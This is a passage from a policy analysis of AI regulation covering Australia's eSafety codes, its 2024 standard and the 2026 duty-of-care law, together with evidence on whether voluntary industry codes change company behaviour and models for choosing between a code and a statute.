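The provider also needs enough skilled staff to comply at all times. If the service had at least a million active Australian users a month in the previous year, the provider must pay for research into better ways of detecting and preventing abuse. According to a note to section 22, some services run on models they do not fully control. Those services have to use whatever other measures are available.

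Suppose Norwick, the fictional company, launches an image app in Australia with no filters. The app falls into the high impact category, so all these duties apply. If Norwick adds controls that reliably block explicit images, the app leaves the category. Norwick would then normally have to carry out a risk assessment and follow the rules for a high-, moderate- or low-risk service. The exemption is a sensible incentive because the easiest way to avoid the strictest rules is to make the service safer.

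The result is different if Norwick sells its model to other businesses, which build their own apps with it. The Australian standard treats that as an "enterprise" service and places it in the lowest tier, where the duties mainly concern giving information to the Commissioner. The business that offers the app to the public has the heavier duties, but it may be a small firm that cannot retrain the model or inspect its training data. The European code puts most of the work on the company that developed the model.

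### What it requires of sites that distribute models

The standard has separate rules for "model distribution platforms", where users can upload AI models for others to use. Under section 13(3), the platform's terms must require account holders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that a model they upload will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The terms must also allow the platform to remove a model that people use to generate such material. If the platform learns of a breach of these terms, it must enforce them, and in court it would have to produce evidence of what it did.

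Section 15(4) requires a site to take appropriate action, such as limiting access, once it becomes aware that people are using a model to make this material. Section 22(2) adds a more general duty to deter and disrupt such use. A site therefore cannot just wait for complaints, but the standard does not require it to test every model before publishing it.

These rules have two weaknesses. First, the site is mostly not responsible for images that someone makes on a home computer with a downloaded model, and removing the model from the site does not delete copies people already have. Second, letting visitors generate images on a distribution site does not make it a high impact generative AI service under the standard. The detailed list in section 22(3) would therefore not apply to such a site, although visitors could use it much like an image app.

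### The 2025 codes and companion chatbots

In July 2024 eSafety asked industry for a second set of codes, on pornography, high-impact violence and material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Much of this material is legal for adults, so the codes aimed to keep it away from children. Inman Grant registered three codes in June 2025, for search engines, hosting services and internet providers. She registered the other six that September, after further talks with industry. These cover generative AI services, companion chatbots (designed to act as a friend or romantic partner), app stores, games and social media. AMTA (2025), one of the five industry associations that wrote the codes, said they would take effect six months after registration, so the September codes were due to start in March 2026.

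According to eSafety, any service that exists at least partly to distribute pornography or other high-impact material must check that its users are old enough. A companion app that sells sexual role play seems to fall into this group. App stores must make sure that apps have suitable age ratings, and must check users' ages before letting them download apps rated 18+. Services also have to give all Australians tools to limit their own exposure.

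Inman Grant's reasons for including chatbots were partly anecdotal. eSafety had heard of children as young as ten who spent up to five hours a day talking to AI companions, sometimes sexually. Chatbots had also allegedly encouraged children to harm or kill themselves. Anecdotes do not show how common a problem is, but waiting for a long-term study of companion chatbots would have delayed regulation until the children in the study had grown up.

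Age checks create a privacy problem because adults may also have to prove their age. The codes require companies to follow privacy law and to consider whether the effect on privacy is proportionate to the safety benefit. This rules out the most careless methods but lets each company decide how much information is too much to collect.

Inman Grant presented the industry's authorship as an advantage, saying the public could be confident that the codes reflected what the industry itself considered proportionate and feasible. A critic could count this against the codes, since a company has little reason to call an expensive measure feasible. The main protection against this is the Commissioner's power to refuse a draft, and her refusal of the storage rules showed she was willing to use it.

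### Enforcement against generative AI services

The standard produced results within a year of taking effect. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services people had used to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. The services had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. In November the company blocked Australian access to them.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, changed its terms the same month, after eSafety warned it that Australians were misusing some of the models on its site. Account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk that a model they upload will produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. This requirement closely follows section 13(3) of the standard.

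eSafety achieved both results without asking a court for a penalty. They are modest, though. The British company stopped serving Australians but did not have to close its services elsewhere, and a changed contract protects children only if Hugging Face enforces it.

In October 2025, before the new codes applied to them, eSafety used a separate power to require four companion chatbot companies (Character Technologies, Glimpse.AI, Chai Research and Chub AI) to explain how they were protecting children. When the codes took effect in March 2026, Inman Grant promised to act against "failures or foot-dragging", according to eSafety. The codes had been in force for less than nine months when Parliament voted to replace them, too short a time to judge them by their results.

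### Why Parliament passed a duty of care

An independent review of the 2021 Act had already found that Australia's codes and standards had "delivered important protections" but were no longer sufficient, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). The review found the system for making codes burdensome, complicated and too focused on harmful material instead of how companies design their services. It recommended a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm; Britain and the EU had by then adopted broader duties to manage risk.

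The criticism of the focus on material is particularly relevant to chatbots. Australia's codes and standards use content categories taken largely from film and publication ratings. These work reasonably well for an explicit image, but poorly for a chatbot that never mentions sex or suicide but tells a lonely twelve-year-old that it loves her and will miss her if she logs off.

The Digital Duty of Care Act passed on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that in return the Greens won a right for individuals and groups to sue companies that breach the duty. They also won an external complaints body and higher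 fines, of up to A$109 million or 5 percent of global revenue. The maximum fine for breaking a code had been A$49.5 million.

The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador objected that "vaguely defined" harms and large fines would push companies to censor lawful speech, and that the law would disproportionately burden American firms. Mallesons (2026), a law firm, also raised the risk to free expression and the practical difficulty of treating users differently by age.

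The objection about vagueness has some merit. A company that can be fined heavily for allowing too much, but not for removing too much, will tend to remove too much. The government department acknowledged that services might become more cautious than it intended, and proposed to address this through guidance. Its cost estimate of A$1.4 million a year does little to address the ambassador's concern, because it covers only Australian businesses and many of the largest services are American.

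### What the Act adds on chatbots and fake nude images

The Act bars AI chatbots from building emotional intimacy with children. This goes further than the 2025 codes, as eSafety describes them, because it covers the relationship itself and not only what the chatbot says about sex or self-harm. The ban will also be harder to enforce, because a regulator can recognise an explicit image quite easily but will have to judge when a friendly homework helper has become an emotionally intimate companion.

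Companies must also assess their risks in writing every year, according to Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*. The draft that the government published in September, the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), gives more detail, though the House later made 23 amendments. Under the draft, a company responsible for an online service must ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". What is practicable depends on how likely and serious the harm is, what the company should know about it, and how preventing it would affect costs and privacy. The Commissioner could also test services using false identities, and could generate material with AI as long as this was not a crime. An investigator could then pose as a thirteen-year-old to see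 how a chatbot responds. This would provide some of the technical scrutiny that Inman Grant has called for.

The powers over fake nude images are already in effect. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that the Commissioner can issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites designed or used predominantly to generate such images. In the September draft, the removal notices went to app stores and search engines, which would normally have 24 hours to take down the app, links or advertising. This is a practical way to deal with a nudify company abroad that ignores letters from Australia, because it still needs Apple, Google or another large company to find customers.

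Because of the word "predominantly", the power would not cover a general image generator that some people misuse to make fake nude images of their classmates, if most people use it for something else. eSafety would have to rely on the 2024 standard for now, and on the duty of care once that begins.

### What happens to the codes and standards

The existing codes and standards remain in force for now. Under the September draft, they would end and the duty of care would begin one year after the bill became law, which would be in late 2027. Stan also reports that the law takes effect in a year and replaces the existing codes and rules.

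The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Digital Duty of Care stakeholder consultation May* (2026) reports that participants had asked the government to avoid an abrupt replacement. They wanted at least twelve months to prepare, and they wanted companies that followed a code to be treated as meeting the duty during the transition. They seem to have got the twelve months, but the September draft's transitional rules did not include the second request. That request was riskier for the public, because a company could have followed a code that did not mention emotional dependence and then claimed to have met a duty intended to cover it.

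If Taylor wins in 2028 and repeals the Act, the codes will already be gone. Unless his government restores or replaces them, Australia could end up with weaker rules for chatbots than it had in 2026.

### Did the codes fail?

The main arguments that the codes failed are that they took too long and left gaps. eSafety first requested codes in April 2022, and the last ones took effect in March 2026, almost four years later. By then Australia had a separate code or standard for each part of the industry and each broad class of material. A company with a search engine, an app store and a chatbot had to work out which rules applied to which product, and a new kind of harm could fall outside all of them.

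Australia had enforceable rules on AI-generated abuse material from 2024, about three years before the duty of care is due to begin. Those rules made at least one nudify company leave the country and one large model-hosting site change its terms. Parliament might have legislated sooner without the codes, but nothing in the Act's history suggests that Parliament was close to doing so in 2023.

The case that the codes helped prepare for the statute is weaker. The review took its main idea from Britain and the EU. The September draft does keep some of the 2024 standard, such as a risk assessment before a company makes a significant change to its service. eSafety also gained several years of experience examining companies' safety measures. Both will be useful, but the regulator wrote the standard after industry had declined to write a strong enough code.

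The codes therefore worked best where companies were willing to accept a specific new measure, as with search engines. When companies were unwilling, as with file storage, the Commissioner had to use her power to write the rules herself. Neither approach dealt well with harms caused by a service's design.

The new duty covers those harms but is much less specific about what companies must do. The 2024 standard requires an image service to check its training data, prompts and outputs for child abuse material, whereas the September draft requires it to do what is reasonably practicable. The draft lets the Commissioner publish guidelines and set requirements for risk assessments. If she doesn't carry over the more specific instructions before the standard ends, companies will have fewer of them to follow, and eSafety may have to argue in court for measures that are already compulsory.

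## Whether codes change what companies do

A nudify company blocked Australian users after a formal warning from Australia's eSafety Commissioner. Evidence that voluntary codes work is rarely this clear, because a company that signs a code and then behaves well may already have been careful. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had safety policies before the European code existed, so their current policies are poor evidence that the code works.

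### The problem with comparing signatories and other companies

Companies choose whether to sign a code, and whatever leads them to sign may also affect how they behave. Researchers call this selection. A code will look more effective than it is if careful companies sign because they would have to change little, and less effective than it is if companies with bad reputations sign to improve their image.

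A better study measures both groups before and after the code. Suppose testers get harmful answers from signatories' models in 4 percent of attempts, and from other companies' models in 10 percent. A year earlier, before the code, the figures were 6 and 12 percent. The estimated effect of the code is the signatories' change minus the other companies' change:

(4 − 6) − (10 − 12) = 0

Signatories and non-signatories both improved by two points, so the code seems to have made no difference, even though the signatories look much safer. This comparison assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without the code. It also misses any benefit that spreads to non-signatories, for instance if they copy the signatories' tests. And it needs a measure of harm that companies cannot report selectively.

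Compulsory rules are easier to study because companies do not choose whether to join. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a British rule that made listed companies publish their emissions in annual reports. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar European companies. That is encouraging for compulsory disclosure, but emissions are much easier to measure than a model's safety.

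### The chemical industry's code

The best-known study of a voluntary industry code concerns Responsible Care, which the American Chemical Manufacturers Association started in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply, partly because a disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year.

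King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the programme with other chemical companies. They used a federal inventory to which American factories must report toxic chemical releases. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme had any effect. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's releases with those expected from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

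Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known ones. A simple comparison of pollution levels would therefore have been biased against the programme. It is fairer to compare how fast each group improved. The estimates below show how much the yearly rate of emission cuts rose from 1990, after adjusting for size and other differences.

| Unit of comparison | Non-members | Members |
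|---|---|---|
| Whole companies | 11 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Individual facilities | 13 percentage points | 6 percentage points |

At company level, members' improvement sped up by 2 percentage points a year and non-members' by 11, so the estimated effect of the programme is about minus 9 percentage points a year. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members before and after could easily have called the programme a success.

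The evidence that membership slowed companies' improvement is weaker than the evidence that it did not speed it up. Members also improved more slowly on a measure that compares each company with its own branch of the industry. But that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left the programme during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The programme may have helped indirectly by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

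Membership could also have helped poor performers avoid scrutiny. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes how each company is tempted to leave the effort to others because the whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails. Responsible Care had little to counter this temptation, since it did not require outsiders to check companies' self-assessments and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

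The American nuclear industry had a stronger arrangement. Its association twice passed its own assessments of members to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest from this contrast that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". The chemical industry later moved in that direction, saying in 2002 that it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification (The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King has since written that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

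Responsible Care's failure is most directly relevant to codes with no statute behind them, such as Canada's. Like Responsible Care, the European code's safety chapter lets companies set their own limits, but the AI Office can demand their records and require changes. The European code could fail in the same way if the Office does not use those powers.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

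The threat of punishment may matter less than regular inspection. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for and report their own violations. These facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it.

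Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) quotes a companion paper's finding that facilities that promised to police themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The researchers found clear improvement among facilities with clean records, but no evidence of improvement among those with worse records.

Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of the facilities that had made the promise. That makes sense for a facility with a good record, since inspectors can spend their time at other facilities. But if close inspection helps make companies keep their promises, rewarding a signature with fewer inspections could undo the benefit. The EU should take this risk seriously, because the Commission has told companies outside its code that they may receive more requests for information than signatories.

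The finding about threats is harder to apply. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence, so the finding does not mean that penalties are useless. A plausible explanation for it is that a facility that signs only to avoid a penalty has less interest in doing the work afterwards. Several AI companies may have signed the European code mainly to make supervision easier, so the Office would learn more from how they run their tests than from their willingness to sign.

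### The White House pledges

No study of AI pledges comes close to this standard of evidence. The most thorough, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the seven companies that made the original pledges in July 2023 and nine that joined later. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company against documents it had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if those documents showed that it had done what it promised.

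The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. Average scores varied even more across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
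| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The high score for marking content is misleading because companies that do not make audio or image models automatically received full marks. The eight that do averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any commitment.

The paper gives two figures for the security of model weights because it scores Palantir inconsistently. Its summary lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, but its table gives Palantir 100 percent. Security is the weakest commitment either way. Silence is also easiest to defend here, because a detailed public account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them.

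A low score may therefore reflect secrecy rather than neglect. The companies had not promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. Some indicators were also vague. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Two researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 decisions before discussing the rest.

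The scores cannot show whether the pledges changed anything, because the study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that stayed out. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better, which would again be a selection effect. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a pledge, stating what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of the pledge, since they might have done much of the same work anyway.

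### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept their promises by then.

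Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten of them were among the original sixteen. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its former name, Zhipu, still had not published one when the Future of Life Institute graded it in July 2026.

The Seoul commitments probably caused some companies to publish frameworks. Only three of the sixteen companies had one when Alaga and colleagues wrote their grading rubric in 2024, and the other thirteen had a public deadline to publish one. Other causes are possible, including the approach of the European code, but outsiders can at least easily check a promise to publish a document by a set date.

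It is much harder to tell whether the frameworks made the companies safer. Most frameworks scored poorly in SaferAI's study, and Stelling and colleagues found that just three of the twelve companies committed to keep publishing their risk assessments. Outsiders have no obvious way to check whether companies keep the promise not to proceed with a system that is too dangerous, because they would have to know which models a company abandoned and why. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its promise of a unilateral pause is also in some tension with what it agreed in Seoul.

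### Company reports under the G7's Hiroshima code

The G7 countries published a code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process. It lists eleven actions, and organisations have been able to report on them voluntarily through the OECD since February 2025. Twenty organisations did so in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The number had reached only 25 by 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*.

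OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the first twenty reports but does not score them. Larger companies described more advanced risk assessment methods, and developers of highly capable models described thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Marking AI-generated content was a weak area. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but those trying out watermarks and similar tools were mainly the larger firms. This fits poorly with the 92 percent score for marking in the White House study, although the two groups of companies differ and that score was partly automatic.

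The reports are hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributes some of the wide variation among them to the unstructured form that organisations fill in. Participants objected strongly to any ranking because they thought it would punish honesty and discourage others from taking part. They have a point, because a company that admits a weakness can score below one that hides it. But if nobody compares or checks the reports, a company has little to lose by writing a vague one. In October 2026, Saeri and colleagues still described the reports as self-attested and unverified.

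Several participants said that preparing the report had clarified who was responsible for what inside their organisations and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. This is some of the most direct evidence that an AI code has affected what companies do, though it comes from the companies themselves and concerns coordination more than safety.

In May 2026 the OECD opened a second version of the form, which is meant to attract a wider range of organisations, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. More reports would help, but they would not solve the problem of verification.

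Voluntary disclosure also leaves large gaps beyond the Hiroshima group. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the top 100 companies, 32 percent acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment. The sample leaves out leading developers that were not publicly listed, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. Still, companies tend to discuss familiar risks first, so a code that lets them choose which risks to discuss will probably produce less information about newer ones.

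### The European code on disinformation

The EU's code on disinformation has a longer record than any AI code, and its signatories include some of the same companies. The strengthened 2022 version required the largest platforms to report twice a year. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) examined the first reports, which Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter submitted in early 2023. Twitter left the code in May 2023 and no longer had to report under it, but remained subject to the Digital Services Act, an EU statute on online platforms.

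*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) assessed the remaining four companies for the first half of 2024. Two reviewers read the reports for each service and checked claims against other sources where they could. They rated the companies on eight commitments concerning users, researchers and fact-checkers.

| Company | High | Partial | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
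| TikTok | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Only four of the 32 ratings were high. The weakest areas were arrangements for sharing sensitive data with researchers and giving fact-checkers the information they need. Companies listed many campaigns and warning labels but seldom gave figures on whether these changed users' behavior. Microsoft's result looks very poor, though according to the assessment its services, Bing and LinkedIn, have a different risk profile.

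Botan and Meyer also surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries, who sometimes disagreed with the ratings. TikTok's compliance rating for data access was high, but the experts rated its support for research poor. They called Meta's support for research excellent, although its compliance ratings on the three research commitments were partial or low. The survey measured opinions, and the ratings depended heavily on what companies reported, so neither reliably measures effect. But a regulator that read only the reports could easily misjudge how useful a company's measures are to the people they are meant to help.

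On 1 July 2025 the code became a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, at the signatories' request. The European Commission now treats it as a "significant and meaningful benchmark" of the largest platforms' compliance with the Act. The Act also requires those platforms to pay for yearly independent audits, which cover commitments made under such codes. The main weakness the 2024 assessment found was that outsiders could not verify many of the claims. Audits address this, but a company can still withdraw from a commitment before an auditor tests it.

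This experience transfers fairly well to generative AI because it involves several of the same companies and the same habit of reporting activities instead of results. It transfers less well to dangerous capabilities because researchers can often see when a public post lacks a warning label, but not when a laboratory has skipped a test.

### What makes generative AI harder to study

King and Lenox compared about 1,500 companies, but the European code's safety chapter applies to only a small number. With so few, a new chief executive or one bad model could outweigh the effect of the code. Most of the leading American developers have signed at least part of it, so Meta is almost the only company researchers can compare them with.

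A code can also work better in a small group of companies, because they can watch one another. That may have helped in the nuclear industry, but regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators. AI developers are racing one another, so a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

Fast product cycles also make a code's effect hard to measure. The chemical study followed the same substances for ten years, but an AI safety test may be out of date within months. Models also become more capable, so harm could rise even while safeguards improve. Researchers could partly solve this by running the same new test on models that each company released before and after signing, if the older models are still available. They would still struggle to separate the code's effect from everything else that changed between the models.

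The chemical study also depended on compulsory pollution reports, and King and Lenox warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. Nothing as complete exists for AI. The AI Office receives model reports, however, and could ask companies for dated records of their earlier tests. It could then compare how long each company gave outside testers with its models before and after signing, and ask Meta for the same information. If signatories moved towards the 20 business days that the safety chapter suggests and Meta did not, that would be reasonable evidence that the code had changed how companies test, though not that their models had become safer.

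## When a regulator should choose a code and when a statute

Studies of other industries suggest that codes work better when outsiders check on companies and can act on what they find. A government still has to decide which problems to leave to a code, a question scholars of regulation debated long before generative AI. Some ask in what order a regulator should use its powers, and others ask what kind of rule suits companies whose work officials cannot easily see.

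### Persuasion first, with penalties in reserve

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* is the best-known argument that regulators should try persuasion first and turn to harsher measures if it fails. Braithwaite pictures the options as a pyramid, with cheap, frequently used ones such as advice at the bottom and severe, rarely used ones at the top. In a later summary, *Responsive regulation*, he explains that companies cooperate at the bottom because they know the regulator can move up.

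The sanctions in the middle of the pyramid matter as much as the one at the top. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, argues that regulators can "speak softly" when they have a range of smaller sticks as well as big ones. If the AI Office could only remove a model from the market, no company would expect it to do so over a late incident report. It can also demand documents, test the model and fine the company, so it has a believable response to a small failure. Canada's code, by contrast, has nothing above the lowest level of the pyramid.

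A severe penalty is expensive for a regulator to maintain. Braithwaite (2005) makes this point about poorer countries in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, but it also applies to an AI Office with 40 people working on safety. A company that doubts the regulator could win a long case has less reason to cooperate at the start.

Braithwaite gives the example of Australian nursing homes in the 1980s, where an inspector who found a neglected patient could ask for improvements, come back a month later and take a harder line if nothing had changed. That works when failures are visible and the regulator gets a second chance. If a company gives criminals a model that can shut down hospitals, the regulator may learn that persuasion has failed only after the attack. For harm on that scale, the regulator needs to start some way above persuasion on the enforcement pyramid.

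### Requiring companies to plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three kinds of rule. A regulator can prescribe a method, such as a particular filter on a chimney. It can set a result, such as a limit on emissions, and let companies find their own methods. Or it can require each company to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them, which the paper calls management-based regulation. The choice depends on how much it costs to measure results, and on how much companies differ from one another and change over time.

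| | Companies are similar and change slowly | Companies vary or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are cheap to measure** | Set a result or prescribe a method | Set a result |
| **Results are costly to measure** | Prescribe a method | Require a plan |

Food safety shows why a government might end up in the bottom right-hand corner. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, and new production methods were spreading. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each meat and poultry processor to identify the points where contamination could be controlled, set a limit for each, monitor it and record what it did when something went wrong. The company chooses the limits. Officials do not approve the company's plan beforehand, but they can inspect it and take samples.

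The European code's safety chapter works in much the same way, and for similar reasons. Frontier developers use different methods, change them often and produce risks that nobody can measure well. But the AI Office has fewer ways than a food inspector to discover that a sensible-looking plan is wrong. An inspector can test meat for bacteria, and people who eat bad meat soon fall ill.

Coglianese and Lazer also ask whether the law should make companies plan, carry out their plans, or both. Massachusetts requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but not to follow it. That can be enough if planning uncovers savings. A company that sees a 10 percent chance of saving $1 million should be willing to spend up to $100,000 looking for those savings.

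Safety tests often show instead that a company needs to do something expensive. Suppose Norwick, the invented company, would lose €20 million by delaying a launch as its plan requires, and expects to lose €1 million in penalties if it ignores the plan. If it considers only those figures, it will launch. A regulator that wants companies to carry out expensive plans needs expected penalties that match the expense, unless reputation or conscience makes up the difference. A code can describe a good plan, but the penalties normally have to come from a statute.

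### What the official tests ask

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, lists twelve conditions for judging when to trust an industry with its own rules in *Optimal conditions for effective self- and co-regulatory arrangements* (2015). Seven concern the market, including how many companies it has, whether they share an interest in solving the problem, how badly consumers could be hurt and how fast things change. The other five concern the scheme itself, including whether it has clear objectives and credible sanctions, and whether the regulator has the technical skill to judge industry's proposals. A scheme need not meet all twelve, but ACMA would reconsider one that met very few.

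Britain's communications regulator concentrates on incentives. Ofcom's *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008) sets out five questions:

- Do the companies have a collective interest in solving the problem?
- Would their likely solution be in the public's interest?
- Would individual companies have a reason to stay out?
- Would those that joined have a reason to cheat?
- Can the industry set clear objectives?

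Frontier AI does badly on this test. The companies share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would turn the public against all of them, but each gains by releasing its model sooner. Meta has stayed out of the European code, and members can cheat in ways that outsiders would struggle to detect. Where incentives are weak, Ofcom favours co-regulation if a reserve legal power can correct them, and a statute if it cannot.

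The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Factors in determining regulatory form* describes an Australian government handbook that gives more weight to severity. The handbook recommends considering direct regulation for high-risk, high-impact problems and for industries with repeated or flagrant breaches. Self-regulation may suit low-risk problems that raise no major health or safety concern.

These tests are sensible, but the institutions that wrote them were not neutral. ACMA revised its paper during a government drive to cut regulation, and describes itself as predisposed to a light touch. British law required Ofcom to consider the desirability of promoting self-regulation. OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) bases its list of success factors on 23 case studies, most of which had no independent evaluation. The case studies also leave out areas where self-regulation did not work, so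 the list can show what successful schemes have in common, but failed schemes may have had the same features. Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation named the Press Complaints Commission as a good example of self-regulation, but the phone-hacking scandal discredited it within a few years.

The tests also conflict on variety: ACMA thinks codes work less well when products are varied and hard to compare, while Coglianese and Lazer see variety as a reason to let companies write their own plans. Both can be right. Varied companies find it hard to agree on one set of rules and to notice when a rival breaks them, but a government would find it even harder to write a single detailed rule for all of them. Together, these difficulties favour a law that requires each company to write its own plan over a code that the companies agree among themselves.

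People also disagree about whether rapid change favours self-regulation. ACMA says self-regulation can suit fast-moving markets because fixed rules go out of date. Some respondents to Ofcom made the same argument, but others thought rapid change should make a regulator more cautious about handing over responsibility. The argument for self-regulation is more persuasive about methods, but the argument for caution is more persuasive about supervision, because a company racing its competitors has more reason to cut corners.

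### Six questions

Six questions cover most of this. The last matters a great deal for AI, but the official tests give it little attention, mainly recommending public consultation.

| Question | Favours a code | Favours a statute |
|---|---|---|
| How fast do things change? | Good methods change faster than a legislature can amend a law | The rule will still make sense in several years |
| How severe is the harm? | Failures are small and reversible | One failure could kill people or do permanent damage |
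| What incentives do companies have? | They lose customers when they fail | They profit from the harm, or lose by being the first to stop |
| How easily can others observe a breach? | Customers or rivals will notice it | Somebody needs legal powers to find it |
| Who has the expertise? | Companies know much more than officials about what works | Officials know enough to write the rule |
| Does the decision need democratic authority? | It is a technical choice | It settles who bears a risk or whose rights give way |

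Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because a single severe and irreversible harm can outweigh the rest. The answers also often conflict. For example, dangerous capabilities change quickly, which favours a code, but they could do enormous damage, which favours a statute. Dividing the problem into smaller decisions usually helps, because the duty to run a test and the method for running it can go in different documents.

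### What a company will accept to avoid a statute

Companies often accept a code because they fear something worse. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, built an economic model of this for pollution. A regulator offers a company an agreement, and if the company refuses, the legislature may or may not pass a law. In the simplest version, the company accepts if:

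cost of the code ≤ probability of a statute × cost of the statute

If Norwick thinks there is a 0.3 chance of a statute that would cost it €100 million, refusing the code has an expected cost of €30 million. It will therefore accept a code that costs up to €30 million. But a company that bargains well may get a much cheaper code, because the regulator also wants to avoid the trouble and uncertainty of legislating.

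Suppose the regulator wants three measures from Norwick. A published framework with a system for reporting incidents would cost €4 million, outside testing €10 million, and better protection of model weights €16 million.

| Probability of a statute | Most that Norwick would accept | Measures that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €5 million | Framework and incident reports |
| 15% | €15 million | Framework, incident reports and outside testing |
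| 30% | €30 million | All three |

When the threat is weak, Norwick still signs a code and the minister can still announce one, but the code requires only paperwork. A regulator can always get more signatures by asking for less, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of success.

Segerson and Miceli find that a stronger threat of legislation generally produces a stronger agreement. With a single company, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, and if a law is likely enough, the result can be as good as the ideal law. With several companies, each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent a law. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, find that part of an industry may still have reason to join while the rest benefits for free. This is a problem for a frontier AI code because a company that stays out could be the one that causes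 a disaster.

### What the simple model omits

Companies can change the probability of a statute, which the simple version treats as fixed. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) model a company that can take some precautions before the talks begin. A statute would then achieve less, so the regulator puts less effort into getting one passed, and the threat weakens.

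In their model, the most a company will accept is the probability of a law times its cost, plus the probability of no law times what the company already spends. If Norwick already spends €10 million on precautions and the chance of a statute stays at 0.3, its ceiling rises to €37 million:

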